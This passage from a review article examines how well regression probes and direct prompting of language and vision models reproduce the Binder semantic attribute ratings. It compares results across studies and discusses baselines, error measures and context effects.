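Researchers who want to know whether a model encodes loudness need the attribute-wise comparison. Word-wise correlation better shows whether the predicted ratings describe a particular word well. Chersoni and colleagues also used a stricter test, comparing each predicted row of ratings with all 534 actual rows and checking whether the right word was among the ten closest. The right word was in the top ten for 76% of words with BERT vectors and 1% with random vectors. Predicting the average profile for every word would fail this test because it would retrieve the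 same ten words every time.

### Measures used in the main studies

The main studies measure success in different ways:

| Study | Main measures | Direction of comparison | Reference point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utsumi | Rank correlation | Attribute-wise and word-wise | Other word vectors |
| Turton and colleagues | R² | Attribute-wise | A static embedding |
| Chersoni and colleagues | Rank correlation, R², retrieval of the right word | Attribute-wise and word-wise | Random vectors |
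| Herasimchyk and colleagues | Rank correlation, squared error | Apparently word-wise for the correlation | Random ratings, and the ratings predicted from themselves |
| Oneata and colleagues | RMSE, mean absolute error | Attribute-wise | An untrained image encoder |

Herasimchyk and colleagues don't say explicitly whether they computed their correlation across attributes or across words. They describe it as a way to "compare feature rankings", which suggests that they ranked the attributes within each word. If so, part of their correlation of 0.74 may come from the average profile. Their random baseline of 0.01 doesn't measure how much, because they replaced all the ratings with random numbers, which have no average profile to learn.

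Their other reference point shows how much the regression method itself limits the score. They used partial least squares with 20 components to predict the ratings from the ratings themselves. The correlation was only 0.90, because the method reduces 62 attributes to 20 components. Ordinary least squares would copy the ratings and score 1, so 0.90 is not a ceiling for other kinds of probe.

Oneata and colleagues report the mean absolute error, the average size of the errors, as well as RMSE. For Gemma, the mean absolute error is 0.51, and RMSE is 1.31 times as large. The ratio would be about 1.25 if the errors followed a normal distribution, which suggests there are somewhat more large errors than that distribution would produce. The mean absolute error also needs a baseline, and the best constant guess for this measure is the median rating, not the mean.

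### Untrained networks and shuffled predictions

Comparing a model with an untrained copy shows what training adds. Oneata and colleagues did this with SigLIP, an image encoder that learns to match pictures with text. They gave the same photographs to a copy with the same architecture but random weights, and fitted the same kind of probe. The average RMSE was 1.43 for the untrained copy and 0.71 for the trained model. Both produce vectors of the same length, so the difference must come from training.

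A network with random, untrained weights can still preserve some information about a photograph's colours and brightness, and a probe can use it. The gap between the trained and untrained versions therefore measures what training contributed, not everything the vectors contain.

An untrained network cannot replace the mean baseline either. If the typical SD for the photographed objects were 1.0, an RMSE of 1.43 would mean an R² of about −1, so guessing the average would roughly halve the untrained encoder's squared error. The formula in the previous section shows how a probe can do worse than the mean. With 124 training words and 300 uncorrelated, uninformative coordinates, a least-squares probe has an RMSE about 31% above the mean baseline. With 1,024 such coordinates, the excess is about 7%. Because the excess depends on the number of coordinates, an untrained encoder is a poor baseline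 for a static embedding with far fewer dimensions. Random vectors with the same number of dimensions as the embedding would be a fairer one.

Shuffling the predictions gives another baseline, which is easier to beat than the mean. Kolling and colleagues asked four language models to rate words directly and averaged the answers. For words without context, these averages had a mean squared error of 2.59 against the new human ratings, compared with 6.53 after shuffling. The reliability of 0.84 implies that noise makes up about 16% of the variance in the human means. Since the noise variance is 0.36, the total variance is about 0.36/0.16 = 2.25. Giving every pair the average human rating would therefore have produced a lower squared error than the models did.

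The models' answers still had a correlation of 0.73 with the human ratings. Their main problem was that they were too low, averaging 2.18 when the human ratings averaged 3.23. Correcting this offset alone would reduce the squared error to about 1.49. A regression probe learns the right level from its training words, but a language model that rates words directly has no such correction.

Some measures have a chance level well above zero. Herasimchyk and colleagues also counted how many of a word's ten nearest neighbours in the actual ratings were among its ten nearest neighbours in the predictions. The share was 56%, but it was still 19% when the ratings were random numbers, probably because they looked for neighbours only within each test fold. A fold has about 53 words, so ten words picked at random from the other 52 would include 19% of the true neighbours on average.

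### Scores on ratings split at the median

Splitting the ratings at each attribute's median gives a known chance level. Oneata and colleagues scored the yes-or-no predictions with F1, for which random guessing would give about 50. Gemma's probes scored 76.3, about halfway from chance to perfect, and the untrained encoder's probes scored 59.8. Always giving the same answer could not produce Gemma's score, so even without a mean baseline, this result shows that Gemma's vectors help to separate words with higher ratings from words with lower ones.

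Because the split discards the size of the ratings, the scores can't measure how accurate the predicted ratings are. A perfect score may also be impossible, since rater noise can move words across the median.

### Uncertainty over words and folds

An average over test folds doesn't show how much the result depends on the choice of words. Oneata and colleagues averaged ten results from two rounds of cross-validation. These results are not independent, because any two training sets within a round share 93 of their 124 words. Repeating the split shows how much the score depends on the division into folds, but both rounds use the same 155 words.

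The choice of words can add considerable uncertainty to the error. If a probe's errors are roughly normal, the standard error of its RMSE is about RMSE/√(2n). For an RMSE of 0.67 on one attribute and 155 words, this is 0.04, which gives a 95% interval of about 0.60 to 0.74. Averaging over 65 attributes narrows the interval, but by less than it would if the attributes were independent, because they overlap and a word that is hard to predict on one may be hard to predict on others.

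Researchers often calculate such an interval with the bootstrap. They draw 155 words at random from the original 155, allowing repeats, recalculate the score from the held-out predictions for those words, and do this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the scores form the interval. Kolling and colleagues resampled their 323 word-attribute pairs this way. They found that, for words without context, the language models' correlation with human ratings was 80% of the noise ceiling, with an interval from 75% to 85%.

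The researcher should resample whole words, keeping all 65 errors for each, so that the interval reflects the links between attributes. To compare two models, the researcher should use the same resampled words for both and calculate the interval for the difference between their scores. This matters for small gaps, such as that between Gemma (0.67) and DeBERTa v3 (0.68). Resampling should follow prediction, because resampling before the split into folds could put copies of one word in both the training and the test set.

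This kind of interval treats the fitted probes as fixed, so repeated splits are still useful for checking how much the predictions depend on the training words. Utsumi, and Turton and colleagues, ran significance tests on differences between models across the 65 attributes instead of across words. Because many attributes rise and fall together, such tests can make a difference look more certain than it is, and they don't show whether it would hold for other words.

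### What to report

A report of a probe on the Binder ratings should include:

- the list of words and attributes, the rating scale and the treatment of missing ratings;
- the SD, mean baseline, RMSE and R² for each attribute, as well as the averages;
- attribute-wise correlations, and the score of the average profile next to any word-wise correlation;
- an estimate of rater noise and the assumptions behind it;
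- results for an untrained network or random vectors of the same length, with the same kind of probe;
- intervals from resampling the words, and the variation between repeated splits;
- the held-out prediction for every word and attribute, so that others can calculate any measure that is missing.

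## What the probes have found in language and vision models

Regressions can predict the Binder ratings fairly well from most of the trained vectors researchers have tried, including those of models that learned only from text or only from pictures. The differences between kinds of model are often no larger than those caused by the choice of regression or by how the vectors were extracted. The studies' results differ most on which attributes are easy to predict, partly because the studies used different words and measures.

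### Static word vectors

In 2018, Utsumi compared three ways of building static embeddings: Skip-gram, which learns vectors by predicting the words near a given word, GloVe, and an older counting method called PPMI. Each method learned from two text collections. Utsumi then predicted the ratings from each set of vectors twice, once with a linear map and once with a small neural network. These are the rank correlations with the actual ratings, calculated attribute by attribute and averaged:

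| Vectors | Wikipedia, linear | Wikipedia, network | American English, linear | American English, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skip-gram | 0.549 | 0.576 | 0.598 | 0.634 |
| GloVe | 0.450 | 0.522 | 0.494 | 0.554 |
| PPMI | 0.429 | 0.483 | 0.454 | 0.440 |

The American English collection gave better results than Wikipedia in five of the six comparisons, although it had less than a third as many words. Reducing its words to their dictionary forms, so that "duck" and "ducks" shared one vector, may have helped.

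The attributes ranked similarly in all 12 sets of predictions. Causal and cognitive attributes were predicted best, followed by social and attention attributes. With the best vectors, all four domains had average correlations above 0.7. Time, space and taste were predicted worst. Sensory and motor attributes were mostly in between, but a few, such as Shape, Texture and Practice, were predicted as well as the abstract ones.

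The vectors predicted emotion ratings reliably better than ratings in the bottom three domains, but not reliably better than those in any other domain. Utsumi took this as support for the theory that people need emotional experience, as well as language, to acquire abstract concepts. That goes well beyond the result, since a middling correlation might only reflect a weakness of these vectors or of the regression. Utsumi's 2020 follow-up found that text vectors predicted emotion ratings well for abstract words.

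Utsumi also compared the predictions word by word. They were good for musical instruments, food, vehicles and human-related categories such as social actions, but poor for many words that describe properties or actions. This may be because most of the words on the list are nouns, so the regression had few property and action words to learn from.

### The choice of regression and unrated words

Turton, Vinson and Smith (2020), in *Extrapolating Binder Style Word Embeddings to New Words*, used five regression methods to predict the ratings from the same GloVe vectors. They trained each method on 95% of the words, tested it on the rest and repeated this for 100 random splits. The average R² ranged from almost nothing to more than half:

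| Method | Average R² |
|---|---|
| Ordinary least squares | 0.03 |
| Ridge regression | 0.29 |
| Random forest (an average of many decision trees) | 0.41 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.51 |
| Neural network | 0.61 |

Overfitting alone could explain the score of 0.03, so the score doesn't show that a weighted sum can't express the relationship. With about 508 training words and 300 coordinates, fitting noise adds about 1.45 times the noise variance to the squared error, by the formula for uncorrelated coordinates. If the best possible weighted sum explained 60% of the variance, the noise would be the other 40%, and the expected error would be 0.40 × 2.45 = 0.98 of the total variance, which is an R² of 0.02. Turton and colleagues also suspected overfitting, since ridge regression did much better.

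The nearest-neighbour method fits no weights. It predicts a word's rating by averaging the ratings of the training words with the most similar vectors. It still explained half the variance, so vectors can achieve most of the best score just by placing similar words close together.

With the neural network, Word2Vec vectors (Word2Vec covers Skip-gram and a close relative) scored 0.60, and Numberbatch vectors scored 0.65. Numberbatch adjusts text-based vectors using ConceptNet, a network of facts about words that people helped compile, so its higher score can't be credited to learning from text alone.

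Turton and colleagues then used Numberbatch to predict all 65 ratings for the 39,707 words in the Lancaster Sensorimotor Norms, a much larger set of ratings on other features. Most of these words had no Binder ratings to check the predictions against, so the researchers tested whether the attributes were related to each other as they were for the original words, for example whether words rated high on Pleasant were still rated high on Happy. They described each attribute by its correlations with all 65 attributes, once for the original words and once for the new ones. The two descriptions of the same attribute had an average similarity of 0.985, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.063 for descriptions of different attributes.

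This is a weak test, because a network trained on the original ratings will tend to reproduce their correlations even if it is wrong about individual words. If it rated a pleasant new word as unpleasant, for example, it would probably rate the word as unhappy too, and the two ratings would still be correlated. The predicted ratings also did about as well as established word vectors at estimating how similar people find pairs of words, which is a more useful result.

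### Transformers and static vectors

Chersoni and colleagues compared eight kinds of static vector with BERT and ELMo, two models that give a word a different vector in each sentence. BERT and the best static vectors both had an average attribute-wise correlation of 0.77. Those static vectors came from a version of Skip-gram that learns from grammatical relations, such as "duck" being the object of "feed", and not just from which words are nearby. ELMo reached 0.76 and GloVe 0.69.

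When the researchers used the predicted ratings to identify individual words, the right word came first for 30% of words with BERT and 23% with the best static vectors. They found no clear difference in the kinds of attribute that static and contextual models encode, and suggested that the real advantage of BERT and ELMo is that they can represent how a word's meaning changes with context.

Their design may have put BERT at a disadvantage, however. They took its vectors from the output layer and averaged them over random sentences, which mixed different senses of a word. *Deriving Contextualised Semantic Features from BERT (and Other Transformer Model) Embeddings*, a later study by Turton's group, tested every layer of four transformers and also tried hand-picked sentences. These are the average R² values for the best layer of the larger version of each model:

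| Vectors | Random sentences | Hand-picked sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Numberbatch (static) | 0.646 | not applicable |
| GPT-2 | 0.616 | 0.643 |
| XLNet | 0.670 | 0.714 |
| BERT | 0.679 | 0.729 |
| RoBERTa | 0.674 | 0.741 |

With random sentences, BERT scored only 0.033 higher than the static vectors. Hand-picked sentences helped all four transformers, RoBERTa the most, but the researchers had consulted the ratings when picking them. GPT-2 still scored just below Numberbatch when the same layer was used for all attributes. Choosing the best layer for each attribute raised its score with hand-picked sentences to 0.670, above Numberbatch's. The researchers tested the 345-million-parameter version of GPT-2 because the largest version was too big for the comparison.

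Scores generally rose through the layers and then fell slightly towards the end, though a few attributes peaked in the middle layers of BERT. Turton and colleagues grouped the attributes by how their scores changed from layer to layer, to see whether the groups matched Binder's 14 brain-based domains. The match was no better than chance, but one group included Human, Face, Speech and Body, and another included six of the seven sound attributes.

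The regression method can even decide whether BERT or GloVe appears better. *A Method for Studying Semantic Construal in Grammatical Constructions* reports these mean squared errors on the Binder ratings, using several BERT vectors for each word:

| Method | BERT | GloVe |
|---|---|---|
| Partial least squares | 2.32 | 2.37 |
| Small neural network | 0.82 | 1.14 |
| Label propagation | 0.96 | 0.89 |

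BERT has a clear advantage with the neural network, but GloVe is slightly ahead with label propagation, which spreads the known ratings to words with nearby vectors. Any comparison of how well models encode the attributes should therefore include the regression method.

### Meaning in context

A probe trained on one mean rating per word can also be applied to a word's vector in a particular sentence. The result is hard to check because Binder and colleagues did not collect ratings for words in different contexts. In their BERT study, Turton and colleagues therefore used a dataset of 774 property-object pairs, which people had rated from 0 to 5 on each of the five senses. "Abrasive", for example, had a touch rating of 4.81 with sandpaper but 2.37 with lava.

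The researchers trained new probes on these ratings. BERT vectors for the property word in its pair gave an average R² of 0.73. When they averaged each property's vectors over its two pairs, which removes the difference between sandpaper and lava, R² fell to 0.61. Context helped most for taste, raising R² from 0.61 to 0.80. The five published R² values for Numberbatch average 0.47. This is good evidence that BERT's vectors carry information about how a neighbouring word changes the sensory meaning, although it covers only five ratings and very short contexts.

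The test of the full set of attributes was less direct. The task was to decide whether a word has the same sense in two sentences. Comparing BERT's vectors gave the right answer for 68% of pairs, and comparing the 65 predicted ratings gave it for 67%. So the predicted ratings kept nearly all the information that BERT's vectors provided for this task, but neither method was very accurate. In one of the failures, "caught" referred to something catching fire, but its predicted ratings were high for Biomotion and Body, as if someone were catching a ball.

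Chronis and colleagues used a finer measure. They took about a million pairs of uses of the same noun and tested whether the predicted ratings differed more when the two senses were further apart in WordNet, a dictionary arranged by meaning. The best correlation was 0.30 for the Binder attributes, compared with 0.41 for BERT's own vectors and about 0.41 for predictions of listed properties, such as those in the McRae norms. Reducing each use to 65 ratings therefore lost some useful information. Two senses of a word may well differ in ways that none of the attributes covers.

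Individual predictions can still be sensible. For "haunt" in a sentence about a place said to be full of demons, the attributes with high predicted ratings included Harm, Unpleasant, Sad and Angry. Chronis and colleagues also used this method across their three sets of norms to study grammar. They found, for example, that predictions for a noun suggest a more active role when it is the subject of a sentence than when it is the object.

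Chersoni and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise groups of verbs from their predicted ratings, then looked at which attributes had the largest weights to explain what the classifiers had learned. For verbs like "run", these were Lower Limb, Motion, Path, Fast and Biomotion. For cooking verbs, the top three were Taste, Temperature and Smell. Most of these verbs were not in the Binder data, so the results suggest the predictions carry over to new words, at least at the level of whole groups.

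### The first studies of pictures and sounds

*Investigating Inner Properties of Multimodal Representation and Semantic Compositionality* used the Binder ratings to study visual and multimodal representations in 2017, although Oneata and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they knew of no earlier work that had done so. The 2017 paper compared three kinds of vector: Skip-gram vectors trained on Wikipedia, image vectors from the VGG-19 network averaged over up to 100 pictures of the same thing, and sound vectors averaged over recordings. All three were available for 188 of the Binder words, mostly concrete nouns.

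The main method compared distances between words instead of training a probe. For each pair of words, the researchers calculated the distance between the two vectors and the distance between the two words' ratings within one domain, such as Vision. They then correlated the two sets of distances. A high correlation meant that words with similar vectors also had similar ratings in that domain. This method has no weights to fit, so it can't overfit, but it may miss information that takes up only a small part of the vector, which a probe could pick out.

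The text vectors matched the ratings best in abstract domains such as Social and Cognition. The picture vectors matched them mainly in Vision, Motor and Spatial, and the sound vectors in Vision and Audition. Combining text and pictures improved the match for sensory and motor domains but worsened it for abstract ones. Taste and smell improved the most, perhaps because pictures make food easy to recognise.

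The researchers also fitted a linear map from the vectors to the ratings and used it to study phrases, for example by comparing the profiles of "old man" and "man". They didn't report the error on held-out ratings, so their results can't be compared with those of later probes.

Pictures are harder to use for abstract words. Utsumi (2022), in *A test of indirect grounding of abstract concepts using multimodal distributional semantics*, gave each abstract word a visual vector based on pictures of related concrete words. "Love", for example, might get part of its visual vector from "kiss". Together with text vectors, these indirect visual vectors predicted people's conceptual representations of abstract words better than visual vectors from pictures of the abstract concepts themselves.

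### Language and vision models on 155 objects

Oneata and colleagues made the most direct comparison between language and vision models, fitting the same kind of linear probe to all of them. The table gives the average RMSE in rating points, where lower is better, and the score for predicting whether a rating is above the attribute's median, where higher is better:

| Model | Learned from | RMSE | Median-split score |
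|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | Text | 0.67 | 76.3 |
| DeBERTa v3 | Text | 0.68 | 75.9 |
| SigLIP | Pictures with captions | 0.71 | 75.8 |
| PaliGemma, image encoder | Pictures with text | 0.73 | 75.5 |
| CLIP, image encoder | Pictures with captions | 0.74 | 76.1 |
| Swin-V2 | Pictures, possibly with labels | 0.74 | 74.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, image encoder | Pictures with text | 0.79 | 74.7 |
| DINOv2 | Pictures | 0.80 | 73.2 |
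| CLIP, text encoder | Captions with pictures | 0.81 | 72.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5, image encoder | Pictures with text | 0.83 | 73.8 |
| Numberbatch | Text and ConceptNet | 0.83 | 74.5 |
| MaxViT, larger image set | Pictures with category labels | 0.84 | 72.0 |
| GloVe | Text | 0.89 | 73.9 |
| FastText | Text | 0.91 | 73.5 |
| ViT-MAE | Pictures | 0.94 | 69.4 |
| MaxViT, smaller image set | Pictures with category labels | 1.37 | 61.0 |
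| SigLIP, untrained | Nothing | 1.43 | 59.8 |

The two transformer language models had the lowest RMSE, but SigLIP was close behind. The three static embeddings did worse than most of the image encoders.

Oneata and colleagues describe Swin-V2 as trained on pictures without labels, and treat its RMSE of 0.74 as one of their most surprising results. That description may be wrong for the version they used, because its name refers to ImageNet-22K, a set of pictures sorted into categories, and some Swin-V2 models were trained on those categories. DINOv2 and ViT-MAE are safer examples of learning from pictures alone. DINOv2's RMSE of 0.80 was still lower than those of all three static embeddings.

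Small differences in this table don't mean much. Oneata and colleagues also tested another CLIP image encoder, trained on the same number of examples from different data, and its RMSE was 0.79, compared with 0.74 for the first. That gap is larger than the one between Gemma and SigLIP, so changing the training data within one kind of model can matter more than whether a model learned from text or from captioned pictures.

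The gaps between most models are smaller on the median split. Of the 16 trained models, 14 scored between 72.0 and 76.3, and the same 14 had RMSEs from 0.67 to 0.91. The two measures have different units, but one can put them on a common scale by treating the untrained network as 0% and Gemma as 100%:

| Model | Position by RMSE | Position by median split |
|---|---|---|
| SigLIP | 95% | 97% |
| DINOv2 | 83% | 81% |
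| Numberbatch | 79% | 89% |
| GloVe | 71% | 85% |
| FastText | 68% | 83% |
| ViT-MAE | 64% | 58% |

On this scale, the static embeddings move much closer to Gemma, while the image encoders stay roughly where they were. GloVe's vectors are nearly as good as Gemma's for telling higher ratings from lower ones, so much of GloVe's disadvantage in RMSE comes from errors in predicting the exact size of the ratings. Having shorter vectors may also have hurt GloVe in the regression.

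Training on language did not always help the image encoders. PaliGemma's encoder is SigLIP's with further training alongside a language model, but its RMSE was slightly higher than SigLIP's. CLIP's image encoder did better than its text encoder, although both were trained on the same pairs of pictures and captions.

The evidence on category labels is mixed. MaxViT trained to sort 1.3 million pictures into ImageNet categories was barely better than the untrained network, while ViT-MAE, which learned from the same pictures without labels, reached 0.94. But with 14 million labeled pictures, MaxViT reached 0.84. Oneata and colleagues suggest that labels harm the learning of human-like attributes, mainly because MaxViT did worse than Swin-V2. If Swin-V2 also learned from labels, that comparison doesn't support their suggestion.

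### Learning from text or pictures alone

These results are strong evidence that a model's vectors can carry information about the sensory attributes of things even if it was never trained on images. Gemma learned only from text, and probes on its vectors predicted the ratings at least as well as probes on any of the image encoders. Similarly, probes could predict ratings from DINOv2's vectors, even though it learned from images without captions containing people's descriptions of objects.

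The same pattern appears for listed properties, where SigLIP scored 50.1 and Gemma 49.8, while DINOv2 scored 44.5, well ahead of GloVe at 39.1. The image encoders did better than static embeddings even on encyclopedic facts and facts about what things are used for, which one would expect a model to learn more easily from text.

Both kinds of model had some human help. People had sorted the photographs by concept before Oneata and colleagues averaged the vectors, so the image encoders didn't have to group two very different-looking chairs together. Text provides a similar grouping for language models, because people use the same word for both chairs. For both kinds of model, the probe then learned from human ratings which directions in the vectors mattered.

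The test also included no abstract words, actions or events, so it can't show whether a model trained only on pictures encodes anything about "truce" or "envy". An image encoder receives no sound, so its probe must predict Loud from what loud things such as trumpets look like, possibly just from their category.

Oneata and colleagues also found that most models' scores rise and fall together across the attributes, which they take as a sign that language and vision models converge on similar representations. This evidence is weak for the Binder ratings because RMSE depends heavily on how much an attribute's ratings vary, which is the same for every model. Two sets of vectors with nothing in common could both have low errors for Angry and high errors for Sound. Correlating the models' R² values would be a better test.

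### Easy and hard attributes

The studies give contradictory accounts of which attributes are easy to predict:

| Attribute | Utsumi: rank of its domain out of 14, all words | Chersoni and colleagues: rank correlation, all words | Turton and colleagues: R² for BERT, all words | Oneata and colleagues: RMSE, 155 objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taste | 14th | Among the best | 0.93 | Not singled out |
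| Time | 12th | In one of the hardest domains | 0.69 | Relatively easy |
| Angry | 8th | Negative emotions better than positive | 0.77 | Easiest |
| Loud | 10th | Very well predicted | 0.79 | Among the hardest |

The results for Time, Angry and Loud probably conflict because Oneata and colleagues measured RMSE on objects, and RMSE tends to be low for attributes that vary little. Few photographed objects are events, so their Time ratings probably hardly differ, whereas their Loud ratings differ widely. The full list includes words for events and periods of time, which the probe has to tell apart. Even so, BERT predicts Time only slightly worse than average, with an R² of 0.69 compared with a mean of 0.74 over all attributes, using the best layer for each.

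Oneata and colleagues were also surprised that Benefit, Harm, Pleasant, Unpleasant and Happy were hard to predict. On the full list, BERT's R² is 0.82 for Unpleasant and 0.71 for Pleasant, so its vectors contain a good deal of information about them. Without the R² values for the 155 objects, it's unclear whether the models are worse at predicting these attributes for objects or whether the ratings vary more.

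The conflict over Taste needs a different explanation, because it appears even among studies that used the full word list. Part of the conflict may come from the difference between R² and rank correlation. Suppose that 10 out of 100 words are foods with Taste ratings close to 5, and the other 90 have ratings close to 0. A probe that separates the two groups perfectly but orders the words within each group at random would have an R² above 0.99. Its rank correlation would be only about 0.27, because most of the ranking depends on tiny differences among the 90 other words, which may be largely noise in the ratings.

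This could explain why Taste came last for Utsumi and first for Turton and colleagues, but not why Chersoni and colleagues found it easy to predict, since they used rank correlation, as Utsumi did. Both studies tested some of the same kinds of static vector, but they differed in their training texts, the number of neighbouring words used to train the vectors, and the regression. Applying both regressions to the same vectors would show whether the regression is responsible.

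The studies of the full word list agree more than these examples suggest. In all of them, probes predict causal, cognitive and social attributes well, and they tend to predict attributes of space and time less well. Domain averages can hide large differences between attributes, however. In the Spatial domain, BERT's R² is 0.84 for Landmark but only 0.57 for Away and 0.59 for Number.

Some visual attributes are consistently hard to predict. BERT's R² is 0.39 for Dark, 0.47 for Slow and 0.53 for Bright, compared with 0.86 for Shape and 0.77 for Fast. Turton and colleagues also found Slow hard to predict from static vectors, with an R² of about 0.3. The models may lack this information, or the ratings may vary too little across words for a high R².

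### The models tested so far

The studies cover several generations of models, but not the most capable current ones. Utsumi's 2018 study and the first study by Turton's group used static vectors. Chersoni and colleagues, Chronis and colleagues, and Turton's second study added ELMo, BERT, RoBERTa, XLNet and small versions of GPT-2. The newest language model that Oneata and colleagues probed was the first version of Gemma 2B, from 2024, with about 2 billion parameters. The newest image encoder they probed came from the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL, released in 2025.

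Larger models might well do better. In Turton and colleagues' tests, the larger version of each transformer beat the smaller one, though often by only 0.01 or 0.02 in R². Researchers could fit the same probes to current open-weight models, whose internal vectors are available, but generally not to closed models such as GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, which outsiders can study only through their answers.

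## Asking a language model for the ratings directly

Anyone can ask a language model, even a closed one, the same question the human raters answered and use the number in its reply as the rating. *Psycholinguistic Word Features* (2025) did this for two sets of word ratings other than Binder's, copying the original questions and adding only a request to answer with a number.

Asking the model directly requires no regression and no human ratings for training. A good score means that the model's own answers follow human ratings, whereas a good probe score means that a regression trained on some human ratings can predict others from the model's vectors.

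### Four models rate Binder's words

Kolling and colleagues prompted four open models, one attribute at a time. The prompt told the model that it was an expert in rating words, and asked, for example, how far "bus" is "associated with showing a lot of visually observable movement". The model had to reply with a single number from 0 to 6. The researchers then averaged the four models' answers, as one averages human raters, and compared the results with Binder's mean ratings for all 535 words:

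| Model | Word-wise correlation | Mean squared error | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.61 | 2.16 | 1.47 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.67 | 1.70 | 1.30 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.69 | 1.32 | 1.15 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.74 | 1.53 | 1.24 |
| Average of the four | 0.77 | 1.07 | 1.03 |

The largest model has the highest correlation of the four, but Qwen has the lowest error. The average of the models' ratings does better than any single model on both measures, because some of their errors cancel out.

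The correlation of 0.77 should be compared with a baseline, since word-wise correlations can be high without any information about individual words. When Qiu and colleagues used a random forest to predict their Chinese ratings from random vectors, the word-wise correlation was 0.51 and the attribute-wise correlation was −0.02. A prompted model hasn't learned the average rating of each attribute from human ratings, but it can partly infer these averages from the questions alone, since most things can be seen and few make music.

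Small changes to the wording of the question had little effect on the four models' average. Giving only the attribute's name, such as "Motion", without its definition cut the correlation from 0.77 to 0.60. Removing the sentence about being an expert cut it to 0.70 and nearly doubled Qwen's squared error, from 1.32 to 2.57. That sentence contains no information about any word or attribute, so much of the extra error may come from how Qwen used the scale.

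### Why 1.03 is not comparable with 0.67

The RMSE of 1.03 can't be compared directly with the 0.67 that Oneata and colleagues found for probes on Gemma, because the prompted models rated the full list of words, while the probes predicted ratings only for the 155 photographed objects.

The two errors are also averaged differently. The 0.67 is the mean of the separate RMSEs for the attributes, whereas 1.03 is the square root of the overall mean squared error. For the same predictions, the second method can't give a smaller value than the first. In the earlier example with 30 attributes that vary little and 35 that vary a lot, always predicting each attribute's mean gives 0.94 by the first method and 1.06 by the second.

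Probably the most important difference between the probes and the prompted models is that only the probes learned the usual level of each attribute from Binder's ratings.

Probes on the full word list are a closer match. Herasimchyk and colleagues' regression from BERT had a squared error of 0.86 on 62 attributes, compared with 1.07 for the prompted models. If the prompted models' answers averaged just under half a point too low, that alone would account for the gap.

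### Answers that are too low

Compared with Kolling and colleagues' new human ratings, the models' answers for words without a sentence were about a point too low on average. The squared error of 2.59 splits into three parts:

MSE = (difference in means)² + (difference in SDs)² + 2 × SD of models × SD of people × (1 − r)

The parts are 1.09, 0.07 and 1.43, so the difference in means accounts for 42% of the mean squared error. A few human ratings would be enough to correct that difference. Fitting the best straight line from the models' answers to the human means would leave a mean squared error equal to the variance of the human means times (1 − r²), which is about 1.05 with a variance of about 2.25 and a correlation of 0.73. The RMSE would fall from 1.61 to 1.02 without any new information about individual words.

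Binder's raters had also scored these concept-attribute pairs lower than the new participants did, so the models' scores were only about 0.66 points below those of Binder's raters.

The scale also affects how the models compare with people. Kolling and colleagues calculate that the models' average correlates with the human means as strongly as the average of 2.6 raters would. The models do worse by squared error. Their error of 2.59 falls between the errors expected from one person's ratings (about 3.2) and from the average of two people's ratings (about 1.8), given the rater noise in this study.

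Fine-tuning can correct more than the scale of a model's ratings. *To Words and Beyond* (2026) reports that training on a few hundred human examples generally aligned models' answers with human data. Without fine-tuning, their estimates of how memorable words and sentences are did not correlate with the real values. Like a probe, a fine-tuned model has learned from human ratings, so its error is easier to compare with a probe's.

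### The same word in different sentences

A prompt can include a sentence, which makes it possible to test whether a model's ratings change with context as people's do. Kolling and colleagues gave the models the same sentences as their human raters, one meant to lower each rating and one to raise it. For "bus" and Motion, for example, the bus was parked at the station in one sentence and sped down the highway in the other. These are the average ratings, with the pairs also grouped by Binder's original rating:

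| Pairs | People: lowering | People: no sentence | People: raising | Models: lowering | Models: no sentence | Models: raising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2.67 | 3.23 | 4.23 | 1.58 | 2.18 | 3.54 |
| Binder rating below 2 | 1.73 | 1.78 | 3.36 | 0.57 | 0.69 | 2.21 |
| Binder rating from 2 to below 4 | 2.75 | 3.43 | 4.33 | 1.41 | 2.08 | 3.60 |
| Binder rating of 4 or more | 3.52 | 4.47 | 4.98 | 2.74 | 3.76 | 4.80 |

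The models' ratings moved in the same direction as people's, but further. The gap between the two kinds of sentence was 1.96 points for the models and 1.56 for people, and most of the extra 0.40 points came from the raising sentences. Llama 3.1 8B had written the sentences, but the other three models showed the same pattern.

The correlation with the human means was 0.69 in the lowering sentences and 0.64 in the raising ones. That is as good as the average of about five raters for the lowering sentences and about four for the raising ones, compared with 2.6 for words alone. These numbers are higher because people agreed less about words in sentences, so it took more of them to match the models, not because the models had improved. The correlations don't show whether the models' ratings moved most for the pairs where people's did. Testing that would require correlating the changes themselves.

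### One target for every use of a word

These shifts are a problem for any probe trained on one fixed rating per word. If a probe took its vectors from the raising sentences and predicted the in-context human ratings exactly, its predictions would be 1 point higher on average than the ratings for words alone. Scored against those ratings, its RMSE would be at least 1, which is well above Gemma's 0.67 and worse than the RMSE of a probe that ignored the sentence.

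A word's ratings also vary between sentences that researchers wrote for other purposes. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* (Trott and Bergen, 2026) reports ratings for 112 ambiguous words, each in four short sentences. The ratings use the scales of the Lancaster norms, which run from 0 to 5 and cover six senses and five parts of the body used in actions. On average, a rating in context differed from the Lancaster rating for the word alone by 0.59 points. The largest difference was 4.25, for "jam" in "traffic jam".

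Much of the variation came from differences between senses. For each pair of sentences using the same word, Trott and Bergen took the difference in ratings on whichever of the 11 scales differed most. This difference averaged 1.79 points for unrelated meanings, such as a bat that is an animal and a wooden bat, 1.37 for related meanings, and about 0.93 for the same meaning. Noise could explain much of the same-meaning difference, since each sentence had only around ten raters per scale.

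Binder and colleagues had already fixed the sense of each word by showing raters a sentence. One rating per sense may therefore be an adequate target for many words, provided the vectors come from sentences that use the word in that sense. One rating per spelling is a much worse target because it represents the less dominant meanings of an ambiguous word poorly. Trott and Bergen found that ratings of ambiguous words without context lie closer to those for the more dominant meaning.

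### Regression and prompting on the same words

Peng, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual prediction of semantic norms with language models*, tested both methods on the same words, in English and in Chinese. They expanded the 2023 Chinese ratings to at least 30 raters per word. Their regressions used ridge regression and vectors averaged over up to 500 Wikipedia sentences. Their prompts included one example of a word with a high rating for the attribute and one with a medium rating. The table gives the squared error and the attribute-wise rank correlation over the 59 attributes they compared:

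| Method | English error | English correlation | Chinese error | Chinese correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression, random vectors | 2.17 | −0.01 | 0.73 | −0.02 |
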